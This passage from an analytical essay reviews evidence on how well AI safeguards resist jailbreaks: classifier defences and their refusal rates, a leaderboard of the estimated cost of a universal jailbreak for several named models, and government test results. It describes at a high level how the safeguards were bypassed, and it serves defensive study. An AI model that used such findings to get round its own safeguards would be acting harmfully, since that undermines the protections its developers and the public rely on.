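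Evading the classifiers also made the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguising attacks to harmless science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Their final system adds a classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Testers in the bounty programme had found no such attack on the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version.

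A classifier blocks a harmful reply whether a wrong reward, a conflict of aims or a gap in training produced it, so these results can't distinguish between those causes. They do count against a strong version of the second premise, because the classifiers learned from a limited set of examples and still recognised harmful replies well enough that skilled people needed many hours to get past them. A learned function can evidently cover most harmful replies despite the enormous number of possible replies, at least in a few narrow subjects.

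### How well deployed models resist attacks

The most recent independent comparison is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading models in July 2026 with software that automatically combines known attack techniques. The nonprofit estimated how much an attacker using this software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as biology or cyber attacks.

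| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subject areas, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

FAR.AI warns that these figures assume an attacker with little expertise. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The tests also left out some known attacks, so the top two models may have weaknesses that the software couldn't find.

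The UK government's AI Security Institute drew on two years of tests for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025. Computer Weekly reported that testers found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The institute also found dozens of vulnerabilities in biological safeguards, including new universal jailbreaks, while working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

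In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that differences in models' general capability account for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes improvements in resistance to deliberate investment in defences.

All of these models have enormous output spaces, yet the estimated cost of breaking them varies more than a hundredfold. The size of the output space may help explain why no defence has proved perfect, but it can't explain why Grok 4.5 was so much easier to break than Claude Fable 5. Differences in the reward might contribute, as might differences in filters or in the attacks each developer trained against.

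FAR.AI's test can't separate these possibilities because it measures the whole system, which can include refusal training, filters on prompts and replies, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. A developer could learn more by switching off the filters and running the same attacks on two copies of a model that differ only in the reward used to train them.
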